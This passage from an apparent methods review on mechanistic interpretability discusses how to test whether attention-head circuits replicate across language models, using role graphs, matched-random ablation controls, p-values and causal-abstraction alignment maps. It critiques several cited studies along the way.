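For separately trained models, the researcher must first pair up the heads, and that choice can create overlap. If two models have the shape of GPT-2 small and 14 heads are chosen at random in each, the expected index is about 0.05 with a pairing fixed in advance. If the researcher may pair heads freely within each layer and keeps the pairing with the most matches, about 7.7 heads match on average and the index rises to about 0.38. If heads may also be paired across layers, all 14 match and the index is 1. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the pairing on one task and measuring overlap on another. They can also repeat the search on random circuits and report the resulting overlap.

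Even when two circuits share heads, those heads may do different things in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-2 small's circuits for prompts that name the indirect object first and prompts that name the subject first. Name-mover head 9.9 is in both circuits but receives unrelated signals in each, while heads 3.2 and 4.7 receive closely matching signals. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* compared circuits for two ways of telling a model what is in a box. One group of heads barely overlapped between the two circuits, but patching it from one to the other suggested that it attached objects to boxes in both.

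### Comparing graphs of roles

Comparing roles instead of heads avoids the need to pair individual heads across models. The researcher assigns each head in the target model a role, using tests and thresholds set in advance, and then uses path patching to measure how strongly each group of heads affects each later group. Each role becomes a node in a graph, no matter how many heads fill it, and each connection above a set threshold becomes an edge.

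An invented target model, for example, has 16 layers of 8 heads. The tests find a previous-token head (3.1), two induction heads (6.4 and 6.7), an S-inhibition head (9.2), three name-mover heads (12.0, 12.5 and 13.3) and a negative name-mover head (14.6), but no duplicate-token heads. The table compares the target's connections with those in a simplified version of the GPT-2 small circuit that omits the backup heads.

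| Connection | GPT-2 small | Invented target |
|---|---|---|
| previous-token → induction | yes | yes |
| duplicate-token → S-inhibition | yes | no |
| induction → S-inhibition | yes | yes |
| S-inhibition → name-mover | yes | yes |
| name-mover → output | yes | yes |
| negative name-mover → output | yes | yes |
| induction → name-mover | no | yes |

The target has five of the six source roles and five of the six source connections, so recall is 0.83 for both. Seven connections occur in at least one model, so the Jaccard index for connections is 5/7, or 0.71.

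Connections can also match by chance. If information flows only from earlier roles to later ones and to the output, the target's five roles allow 15 possible connections. Six connections placed at random would include all five shared ones only 0.2% of the time. But this figure overstates the evidence, since a head counts as a name-mover partly because it writes names to the output. The role definitions therefore more or less guarantee the two shared connections to the output. If output connections are excluded, ten connections are possible, and four placed at random would include the three remaining shared ones 3.3% of the time. If the researcher had also identified S-inhibition heads by their effect on name-mover heads, that connection would have to be excluded too, leaving little evidence. The tests that assign roles should therefore not rely on the connections that the comparison is meant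 to check.

The labels must also be specific. A researcher who sorted heads only into "early" and "late" would find the same graph in almost every model. A graph of yes-or-no connections doesn't show how strong they are, so a researcher should report the measured effects alongside it.

### Changing heads and stable roles in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, came close to this kind of comparison, and kept the strengths. They followed the indirect object circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each of three steps in the circuit, they measured what share of the total effect came from heads with the expected role:

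- the share of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference that came from name-mover and copy-suppression heads (which lower the scores of names that the model already rates highly);
- the share of all effects on the name-mover heads that came from S-inhibition heads;
- the share of all effects on the S-inhibition heads that came from induction and duplicate-token heads.

A head counted as a name-mover if it passed a copying test on more than 10% of samples. The test checks whether the head's output would put a name among the five highest-scoring tokens if the head attended only to that name.

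Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model continued to solve the task. But the three shares stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed, mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write directly to the output. They were also high in the larger models. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stays the same while the heads that carry it out change.

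They also used the Jaccard index, but only between checkpoints of the same model, where head numbers do correspond. Components kept changing throughout training, and the circuits of larger models were generally more stable.

The roles did not match perfectly. Unlike the larger models' circuits, Pythia-160M's has no duplicate-token heads. The copy-suppression heads also improve Pythia's performance by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas their counterparts in GPT-2 small, the negative name-mover heads, lower the right name's score. Merullo and colleagues found the same reversal in GPT-2 medium.

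The evidence is strongest for the heads that write to the output. For the connections into the S-inhibition heads, Tigges and colleagues accepted any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, after inspecting its attention pattern. This test is loose enough that many heads could pass it, and it is hard to tell how far a share of 50% exceeds chance without the share for randomly chosen heads. All the models also belong to one family and were trained on the same data, which Tigges and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

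### Numerical comparison in three model families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez et al., 2026), a study from a student workshop, compared six models from three families on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Every model answered at least 98% of 1,000 questions correctly. The researchers then swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, and patched one head at a time from the original run into the reversed one. A score of 1 means patching fully restored the original logit difference.

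| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Relative depth | Its score | Next-best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 15.4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42 | 25.8 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

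In the Qwen models, the strongest heads appear to create the answer. Bhardia and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to look for a separation between "yes" and "no" prompts. In the Qwen models, the residual stream showed no separation as it entered the strongest head's layer, but a clear one soon afterwards. In Llama, the two groups were already separate at layer 13, before the strongest head in layer 15, and in Gemma they began to separate around layer 18, well before layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads and start it earlier.

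The difference in timing is the better-supported half of this conclusion. Gemma's scores are spread out, but Llama's strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as its next-best, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. Relative depth does not separate the families either, since Gemma's strongest head is almost as deep as those of two Qwen models. The lack of separation along the two main directions also does not prove that the information is absent, because it could lie along a less prominent direction.

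The wiring within Qwen is also less uniform than Bhardia and colleagues suggest. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 feeds both of the strongest heads, with path-patching effects of 0.15 and 0.10. Qwen3-1.7B has the same arrangement, with head 15.9 as the sender and effects of 0.25 and 0.15. The other two models do not clearly share it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest head instead feeds two later heads, with effects of only 0.03, and in Qwen3-4B no listed connection exceeds 0.02. Comparing role graphs would therefore show a good match between two of the four models and an uncertain one for the rest.

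Bhardia and colleagues did no path patching in Llama or Gemma because they had no clear set of receiving heads to test. They grant that a circuit may exist in those models in a highly distributed form. Their result is therefore good evidence that the three families don't all share the same localised circuit, but it doesn't establish what Llama and Gemma do instead.

### Whether a replication needs matching structure

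One practical argument for requiring a structural match is that anyone building an edit or a monitor has to know which components to use. The components that matter may also change with the input. Venkatesh found that the most important heads for factual recall differed between easy and hard facts in Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B, but not in the Qwen2.5 models. A monitor attached to a Pythia head might therefore work on one kind of question and fail on the other.

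Comparing wiring can also distinguish mechanisms that give the same answers. One model might detect the repeated name only through duplicate-token heads, and another only through previous-token and induction heads. Both could output "Mary" on every ordinary prompt, but ablating the previous-token heads would disable only the second model. Such differences occur in practice. Pythia-160M, for example, lacks duplicate-token heads.

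The usual argument against requiring matching locations is that components with identical roles can sit in different places. Under that requirement, GPT-2 small would fail to replicate its own circuit after someone reordered its heads, and Pythia-160M would fail to replicate its own from one stage of training to another. Differences in individual connections may matter little too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) derived separate circuits for subject-verb agreement from words of different frequency, in each of five models. The circuits differed in structure, but connections specific to one frequency band were 94 to 99% as efficient on the other bands as a core common to all bands. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of two code models, found that both had circuits for the same concepts, but the circuits were at different depths and built up differently over the layers.

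This reply is a reason not to require matching head numbers or depth, but it does not apply to the connections between roles. Reordering heads leaves those connections intact, and in Pythia they persisted when the heads changed. Someone building an edit or a monitor does not need the source model's locations, only a reliable way to find the heads in the target and evidence that they stay the same across inputs. A claim that the target has the same circuit should therefore require the roles to connect in the same order, with any missing or extra connection reported. Relative depth should be recorded, but a mismatch should not count as a failure.

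A match between two models' role graphs is meaningful only if the heads are labeled with the correct roles. Xu found that even the type of attention pattern behind indirect object identification differs between models, so a researcher who assigns roles by attention pattern alone could draw the right graph but assign some of its roles to the wrong heads.

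## Matching roles and causal effects

Two circuits match functionally if their components perform the same roles and respond to interventions in the same way, wherever those components are in their models. To test this, researchers usually state the role and find components in the target model that might perform it. They then intervene on those components and compare the direction and size of the effect with the effect of intervening on randomly chosen components.

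### Stating a role and finding candidates

A useful description of a component's role specifies where it acts, what it reads and what it does to later components. For example, ablating an S-inhibition head should lower the logit difference and also increase the name-mover heads' attention to the subject.

The statement should also name the task, because a head's effects can change with it. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five open models three facts about which points in a small network are connected. The models had to determine either whether a path led from A to C through B or whether A led directly to C. They shifted one head's output slightly and measured the response in later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the task but not the facts more than doubled the shifted head's influence on one later head (from 0.011 to 0.024)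 and brought its influence on another from −0.0145 to almost zero (0.001).

To find candidates, researchers often screen heads by attention pattern. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* scores each head by its selectivity:

selectivity = (attention to the target positions) / (1 / (T − k)),

where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. On a 256-token sequence with one target position, a head that gives the target 0.4 of its attention has a selectivity of 0.4 × 255, or 102. That just passes the threshold of 100 for a previous-token head. The threshold for an induction head is 50, which came from Pythia 410M. When Xu checked it on three larger models, it captured 94 to 100% of the effect on induction.

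The printed formula can't have produced all the published scores, though, because it cannot give more than 255 on such a sequence and the paper reports previous-token scores in the millions. Dividing by the head's average attention to the other tokens could produce scores that high, and would lower the attention needed for a score of 100 from 0.39 to 0.28. Anyone applying these thresholds to another model needs to know which calculation they are based on.

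### Intervening, with a matched-random control

An ablation has to remove the intended head. GPT-2's attention layer mixes the outputs of its 12 heads before adding the result to the residual stream. Huang audited an existing implementation that zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after this mixing, which removed a little of every head's output. On GPT-2 small, the resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with those from the correct method (r = 0.057), and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

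Ablating several heads can impair a model regardless of what those heads do. Researchers therefore repeat the ablation on a matched-random control, which has the same number of heads in each layer but none of the candidates. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also ablates every head in those layers to measure how much of the behaviour the layers could account for. In one of six small models trained to retrieve a code word, ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four others in that layer left it unchanged. The six models were trained from different random seeds, and each used different heads for the task.

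How many random sets to draw depends on the strength of the claim. Huang drew 1,000 layer-matched sets in GPT-2 small. Ablating the five selected heads one at a time lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for the random sets, and no random set matched the selected heads. If k of B random sets have at least as large an effect as the candidates, the p-value is

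p = (k + 1) / (B + 1),

which is 1/1,001 here. Ten sets cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09. A researcher needs at least 19 to reach 0.05, and 239 to reach it after correcting for tests of four groups of heads in three models.

Many studies draw fewer random sets. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) ablated heads sensitive to the content or the abstract form of reasoning problems. For comparison, it averaged the effect of ablating five random sets and gave a 95% interval for that average. Such an interval narrows as the number of sets grows, so the candidate heads can fall outside it and still have less effect than many of the random sets.

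Huang's 1,000 sets needed no extra model runs because each was an average of single-head effects already measured. However, ablating heads one at a time can miss a role if backup heads compensate, and ablating heads together requires a new run for every random set. Small layers also limit the choice of control heads. Rivière and Trott compared two heads in one layer of Pythia-14M with the layer's other two heads, the only control pair available.

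### Roles defined by attention and roles defined by effect

A researcher can define a name-mover head by its attention pattern (it attends from the final token to the indirect object) or by its effect (it raises the score of the name it attends to). These definitions can select different heads. For example, a test of attention alone would also select negative name-mover heads, which attend to the same name but lower its score.

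Screening heads by their attention can also select heads that lack the intended pattern. To find heads that continue sequences such as days of the week, Xu ranked heads by how much they attend to the current token relative to other tokens. The top-ranked head in Pythia 1B put 7% of its attention on the current token and 91% on the previous token.

Conversely, a head can have a large effect without an informative attention pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in Pythia models by how much ablating each one changed the correct token's probability. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, were attention sinks, meaning they attended to the first token of the text from every position. The study excluded heads that were becoming sinks, which makes the remaining patterns easier to interpret but leaves out some of the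 largest effects.

### Four tasks in three models

Xu, in a single-author preprint, applied the screen-and-ablate procedure to four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 alternative MLP blocks, or experts, in a layer. The other two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Besides indirect object identification, the tasks were:

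- greater-than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1532 to the year 15" with a later year;
- successor sequences, in which it continues a list of five days, months or numbers;
- variable binding, in which it recalls which of two people lives in which city.

Xu ablated each group of heads by replacing their outputs with the batch average and measured the change in top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right token first. Indirect object identification had four groups. Previous-token and induction heads had to pass the selectivity thresholds. The name-mover group was the five heads that most favoured the indirect object over the subject at the final token. The S-inhibition group was the five that attended most to the subject, provided they gave it at least twice as much attention as they gave the indirect object. The table gives the changes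 in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The main cause was the group of heads whose ablation hurt performance most: the previous-token heads in Pythia, the S-inhibition heads in OLMo and the name-mover heads in OLMoE. Ablating the previous-token heads in Pythia had no effect on the greater-than task, so the Pythia result is not just general damage.

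Xu sorts such results into five categories.

| Category | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Primary cause | the largest unsaturated effect in that model, and at least 3 times that of the random control |
| Secondary cause | typically 10 points or more and at least 3 times the control, but another group has a larger effect |
| Correlate | the expected attention pattern, with little or no harm from ablation |
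| Interferer | ablation improves performance, both for the group and for its heads individually |
| Null | within about one standard deviation of the control, or at most twice its effect |

The only heads that clearly interfered with the task were in Pythia on variable binding. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and ablating any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded sinks and selected five other heads, ablating those lowered accuracy by 16 points. Excluding sinks did not work in OLMo, where they included three heads that helped with the task. Xu therefore recommends ablating every selected head individually as well as together.

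The full grid has 12 cells, one for each task in each model. It lists the main cause and the change in accuracy. "Task heads" are heads selected by a screen made for that task.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | previous-token (−82) | S-inhibition (−32) | name-mover (−18) |
| Greater-than | task heads (−69) | none; only the margin fell | previous-token (−6) |
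| Successor | task heads (−38) and previous-token (−28) | task heads (−81) | previous-token (−58) |
| Variable binding | task heads without sinks (−16) | previous-token (−32) | previous-token (−38) |

### When the margin falls but the answer stays the same

Measuring only accuracy would have missed the effects of two ablations, which made the models less certain but barely changed their accuracy. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads cut the average logit difference between the two names by 76%, from 3.95 to 0.95, while accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points. Ablating OLMo's greater-than heads lowered the margin between right and wrong years from 5.0 to about 3, while accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points.

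Xu concludes that accuracy is the wrong primary measure for ablation studies, yet the grid ranks causes by accuracy, and the choice affects at least one cell. On greater-than in OLMoE, ablating the previous-token heads reduced accuracy more than ablating the task heads did (6.0 points against 4.6). But ablating the task heads had the larger effect on the margin (2.33 against 2.21), which is Xu's preferred measure and would make them the main cause.

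### How well the controls support the grid

Xu drew ten matched-random sets for each task-specific group and divided the group's effect by the average effect of those sets. This ratio is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because it becomes very large whenever the control average is close to zero. Measuring how many standard deviations the group's effect lies from the control average accounts for how much the random sets vary.

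| Heads, task and model | Effect | Random sets, mean ± SD | Ratio | Distance in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition, indirect object, Pythia | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Name-mover, indirect object, OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| S-inhibition, indirect object, OLMo | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Task heads, successor, OLMo | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Name-mover, indirect object, OLMo | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
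| Task heads, successor, Pythia | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The 34-fold effect, which Xu presents as the most specific in the study, is slightly weaker evidence than the 7.4-fold one. With only ten random sets, the standard error of its control average is about 1.6 points. If the true average were −2, the ratio would be 9, and if it were zero, the ratio would be infinite. The ratio for OLMo's S-inhibition heads was also unstable. Xu first compared these heads with a single random set whose ablation raised accuracy, and called the ratio infinite. With ten sets it is 4.8, but Xu's list of categories still gives it as infinite.

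Several labels do not follow Xu's criteria. Xu labels OLMo's name-mover heads a secondary cause, although their ratio of 1.8 and distance of 0.8 standard deviations would make them a null. The successor heads in Pythia and OLMo also have ratios below 2, but the grid lists them as main causes. OLMo's successor heads are all in the first layer, where ablating any five heads is destructive, and Xu acknowledges that a same-layer control is weak there. Xu labels OLMoE's previous-token heads a null on indirect object identification because no single head accounts for the effect, even though ablating the group raised accuracy by 26 points, the largest change from any ablation in that model.

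The ten-set results also omit the previous-token heads, which are the main cause in five of the 12 cells. Ablating these heads lowered Pythia's score on indirect object identification by 82 points, which would be hard to explain by chance. But the 6-point effect on greater-than in OLMoE is small enough to need its own control.

### Whether the three models really disagree

Xu claims that no two of the 12 cells have the same main cause with the same effect size, but the variable binding results cast doubt on this. Ablating previous-token heads hurt accuracy most in both OLMo and OLMoE, lowering it by 32 and 38 points respectively. Each loss is about 41% of the model's original accuracy. The ablated models scored 47% and 53%, about what they would get by choosing between the two cities at random. Two separately trained models could not be expected to match more closely. Xu's claim holds only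 if "same effect size" means a difference of less than six points, and the paper sets no such limit.

This agreement also weakens Xu's proposal that mixture-of-experts models in particular build such tasks on previous-token heads. OLMoE is the only mixture-of-experts model in the study. Three tasks support the proposal, but the greater-than result depends on the choice of measure, and variable binding gave the same result in a dense model. Xu calls the proposal a starting hypothesis and names other mixture-of-experts models to test it on.

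The disagreement on indirect object identification is better supported, but it may not amount to three different circuits. Ablation does the most damage at the role with the fewest substitutes, so two models could run the same chain of roles and still differ in which role has the largest causal effect. Previous-token heads matter less in OLMo and OLMoE than in Pythia, since ablating them did no harm. But GPT-2 small can also detect the repeated name through duplicate-token heads. OLMo and OLMoE may rely on these heads too, but Xu did not ablate them in any of the three models.

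The label "correlate" for Pythia's name-mover heads is also doubtful. Xu argues that the model has computed the answer before these heads act, because ablating them alone does no harm. But ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, 20 points more than ablating the S-inhibition heads alone, and made the model slightly prefer the subject. This suggests that the name-mover heads contribute but have substitutes, although Xu reports no control that ablates ten random heads. Xu also never tested whether the name-mover heads copy names. Tigges and colleagues used a copying test and found causally important name-mover heads in smaller and larger Pythia models.

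Finally, each of Xu's models comes from a single training run. The six small models in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* used different heads despite sharing an architecture and training data. Xu acknowledges that nobody knows whether the most important type of head varies less between runs than the individual heads do. Until someone compares several runs of one model, a difference between Pythia and OLMo could be due to ordinary variation between training runs.

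### A transformer and a model without attention

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) included such a baseline in an earlier comparison of Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, a model without attention heads. Each Mamba layer combines a token with the three before it through a short convolution and carries information further along the text in a running state that every token updates.

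Researchers first trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into features, and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most with its own. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, so changing the architecture reduced the similarity only slightly more than changing the seed did. But correlated activity does not show that two features have the same effects.

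The circuit analysis examined induction on sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B. Path patching replaced parts of Mamba's calculation with values from a sequence with a different token in place of B. Replacing the running state in layer 17 lowered B's logit most, layer 20 had a weaker effect, and the other layers had almost none. The crucial information entered the layer-17 state one token after B, where the convolution had combined A and B.

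A transformer does the same job with a previous-token head, which acts at B, and an induction head, which acts at the second A. In both models, one component joins neighbouring tokens and a later one retrieves the pair. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the two models run the same induction algorithm. The one difference they report is that Mamba stores the pair one token later. They saw the same delay in a preliminary look at indirect object identification.

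They also acknowledge that this comparison is only qualitative, as they had no numerical measure of how well the two circuits agree. The shared description is quite general, since any model that completes A B … A must connect A with B somewhere and retrieve B later. The finding that Mamba joins the two tokens before storing them is more specific, because a model could instead store them separately and connect them only when A returns. A structural test would not have helped, because Mamba has no heads to match with the transformer's.

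### Swapping heads between circuits

Within one model, researchers can test whether two groups of heads do the same job by swapping them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* did this in CodeLlama-13B. Its prompts described the contents of several boxes ("the peach is in Box 1"), then added an object ("Put the watch into Box 1") and asked what a box contained. The researchers traced one circuit for objects in the initial description and another for added objects, and divided each circuit into four groups of heads by role.

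Each group was tested by replacing it in one circuit with the corresponding group from the other. Every head outside this hybrid circuit was then ablated to see whether the right object was still among the model's top predictions. Group D, which attaches objects to boxes and barely overlaps between the two circuits, had the highest accuracy after the exchange. Group C also had little overlap but was less interchangeable, and in Gemma 2 2B it was the only group that failed the test.

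High accuracy after an exchange shows little unless removing group D, or replacing it with random heads, lowers accuracy. The comparison is also between two operations within one model, so it is not evidence that a second model has the circuit. Heads in one model are easy to exchange because they read from and write to the same residual stream. Heads from another model may use a different number of dimensions and different directions for the same information.

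A functional match can also hold in only one direction. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how models trained on protein sequences fill in a missing amino acid when a segment occurs twice. In the model ESM-3, the circuit for segments with small differences also fully handled identical segments, but the circuit for identical segments could not fully handle those with small differences. Researchers should therefore test both directions before calling two circuits equivalent. The paper also reports a similar mechanism in a second protein model, ESM-C, with the difference that only ESM-3 uses neurons sensitive to the protein's folded structure. ESM-3's training included structural data, whereas ESM-C was trained only on sequences.

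### Function as the minimum standard

Trott makes function the minimum standard, and the best reason to do so is that explaining a circuit means explaining what its parts do. If heads in the same positions did different things in two models, an explanation of one would be wrong for the other. A standard based on location would also exclude Mamba.

The main objection is that a loosely stated role matches almost anything. If a name-mover is any head that helps the model choose the right name, every model that can do the task will have some. Requiring a particular attention pattern still leaves room for chance matches, because models have many heads. If 5% of heads met the definition by chance, about 13 heads in a 256-head model would qualify, and the chance that none did would be about two in a million. Keeping the chance of even one false match below 5% would require a definition that no more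 than about one head in 5,000 meets by chance.

A researcher can meet this objection by combining requirements that are hard to satisfy together. For example, a head might count as a name-mover only if it attends to the indirect object, raises the score of whichever name it attends to, and loses its preference for the indirect object when the S-inhibition heads are ablated. The researcher should set these requirements before examining the target model and report how many randomly chosen heads meet them.

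The test should also fail where the role is absent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a check of this kind, in which researchers copied activations from one prompt into another and counted how often the model then gave the first prompt's answer. The copying worked at the layers that carried the answer and never worked at early layers, where it should have failed. The equivalent check for a role is to apply its definition to an early training checkpoint of the target model that cannot yet do the task. If as many heads qualify there as in the finished model, the definition is too loose to support a match.

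## Whether two matching circuits run the same algorithm

Two circuits can have the same roles in the same order and still reach the answer in different ways. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mainly signal the position where the repeated name first occurred. Suppose a target model's S-inhibition heads signal only which name was repeated. They would still make the name-mover heads attend less to that name, ablating them would still lower the logit difference, and the graph of roles would look the same, even though the target excludes a name rather than mainly a position.

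An algorithm here is a set of intermediate variables with a rule for computing each one from the input or from earlier variables. Whether two models run the same algorithm depends on what their components pass to each other, and showing that the components have matching roles does not establish this.

### Causal abstraction

The standard test of whether a network runs a given algorithm comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching activations in the network.

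*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests a very simple algorithm for indirect object identification. If A and B are the two names in order of first mention, the names in a prompt, followed by the correct answer, form the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm's only intermediate variable records which pattern it is, and the algorithm outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

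The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the pattern ABAB, so the algorithm answers "Mary". A researcher can take the variable's value from an ABBA prompt about two other people and insert it into this run, which changes the algorithm's answer to "John". The researcher then makes the matching swap in the network's activations and checks whether the network also answers "John". Repeating this over many pairs of prompts gives the interchange-intervention accuracy:

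accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps)

To make the swap, the researcher has to know where the network represents the variable. An alignment map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable, and its inverse converts them back after the swap. In distributed alignment search, a common method, researchers train the map so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers, then measure how often they do so on new prompts.

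### Two algorithms in one network

More than one algorithm can pass this test on the same network. The invented network below computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network outputs N1 + N2, and a sum above 0.5 counts as 1.

| a | b | N1 | N2 | N3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
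| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm, "either alone", checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and answers 1 if either is true. N1 and N2 hold the results of those checks. Copying N1's value from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) raises the output to 2, which still counts as an answer of 1, as the algorithm predicts.

Another algorithm, "some but not both", works out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The network also contains these variables, if we take "some" to be N1 + N2 + N3 and "both" to be N3. The output is "some" minus "both". In a run on (0, 1), "some" is 1 and "both" is 0. Copying "both" from a run on (1, 1) makes the output 1 − 1 = 0, again as predicted. All other swaps also match the predictions, so the two algorithms each score 100%.

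N3 has no connection to the output and ablating it changes nothing, which is a reason to prefer "either alone". The swaps don't reveal this because of the choice of coordinates. Changing "both" while holding "some" fixed also changes N1 + N2.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same ambiguity in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and tested every possible sub-network. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would fit. They found 159 perfect alignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

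The ambiguity grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started from sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started from algorithms.

For replication, these counts overstate the problem because they treat one algorithm in two places as two explanations, and anyone comparing separate models already accepts that the location can differ. The finding that two different algorithms fitted one network is more serious. XOR is also unusually easy to fit because it has only four possible inputs, and the number of explanations fell as Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four. Language tasks might leave far fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but argue that anyone who thinks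 the problem disappears there needs to show why.

They also point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a model, for instance by transferring an edit. But a researcher who claims that two models run the same algorithm should test at least one rival algorithm on both, preferably with inputs on which the algorithms would give different answers.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

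The alignments in the invented network were linear, meaning that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of neurons. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens without that restriction. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs it. The assumptions are:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
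- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network performs the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If every input produces unique activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them and compute any variable the algorithm needs. If each output also has some activations that produce it, the map can turn any swap into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

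The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, built from reversible neural networks, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn indirect object identification at around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer map, the ABAB/ABBA algorithm aligned almost perfectly with that model at every step they tested, even when its weights were still random. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learned the task, yet the algorithm aligned perfectly with their untrained versions and less well with their trained ones. With maps this flexible, a high alignment score is not evidence that a target model has learned the algorithm.

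With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly in line with the 410-million-parameter model's own performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. It is therefore reasonable for a replication to use linear maps with the same number of coordinates in both models. The researcher should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the target. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained one, the alignment should not count towards replication.

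But a linear map could miss an algorithm that the target does run, because networks appear to encode some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. A low score with a flexible map is also hard to interpret. In a small network trained on a different task, one algorithm's score stayed at about 50% even with the flexible map, and they attribute this to the map being too small.

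Using a linear map also doesn't fix a vaguely specified algorithm. For example, the ABAB/ABBA variable does not specify how a model recognises the pattern. A model that uses duplicate-token heads and one that uses induction heads could both pass, which would be evidence only that both models represent and use the pattern.

### The dispute over group operations

Two research teams had already disagreed about the algorithm in a much simpler kind of network. The network receives two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects and has to identify the single permutation that has the same effect as performing one and then the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. In the set-up that *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes, researchers train the network on a random 40% of these pairs and test it on the other 8,640.

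In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that such networks convert each permutation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and score every candidate answer by how well it matches the product. Rotations are a simpler example of the same algorithm. A 90° turn followed by a 180° turn makes 270°, and a candidate angle c scores 2 × cos(270° − c). The score is 2 for 270°, 0 for 0° and 180°, and −2 for 90°, so the right answer scores highest.

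For permutations of five objects, scores based on two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. Keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. Networks trained from other random seeds used the same general algorithm but learned different sets of matrices, in a different order, which Chughtai and colleagues call weak universality. Two of these networks therefore run the same algorithm if the claim is only that they multiply matrices, but not if it specifies which matrices.

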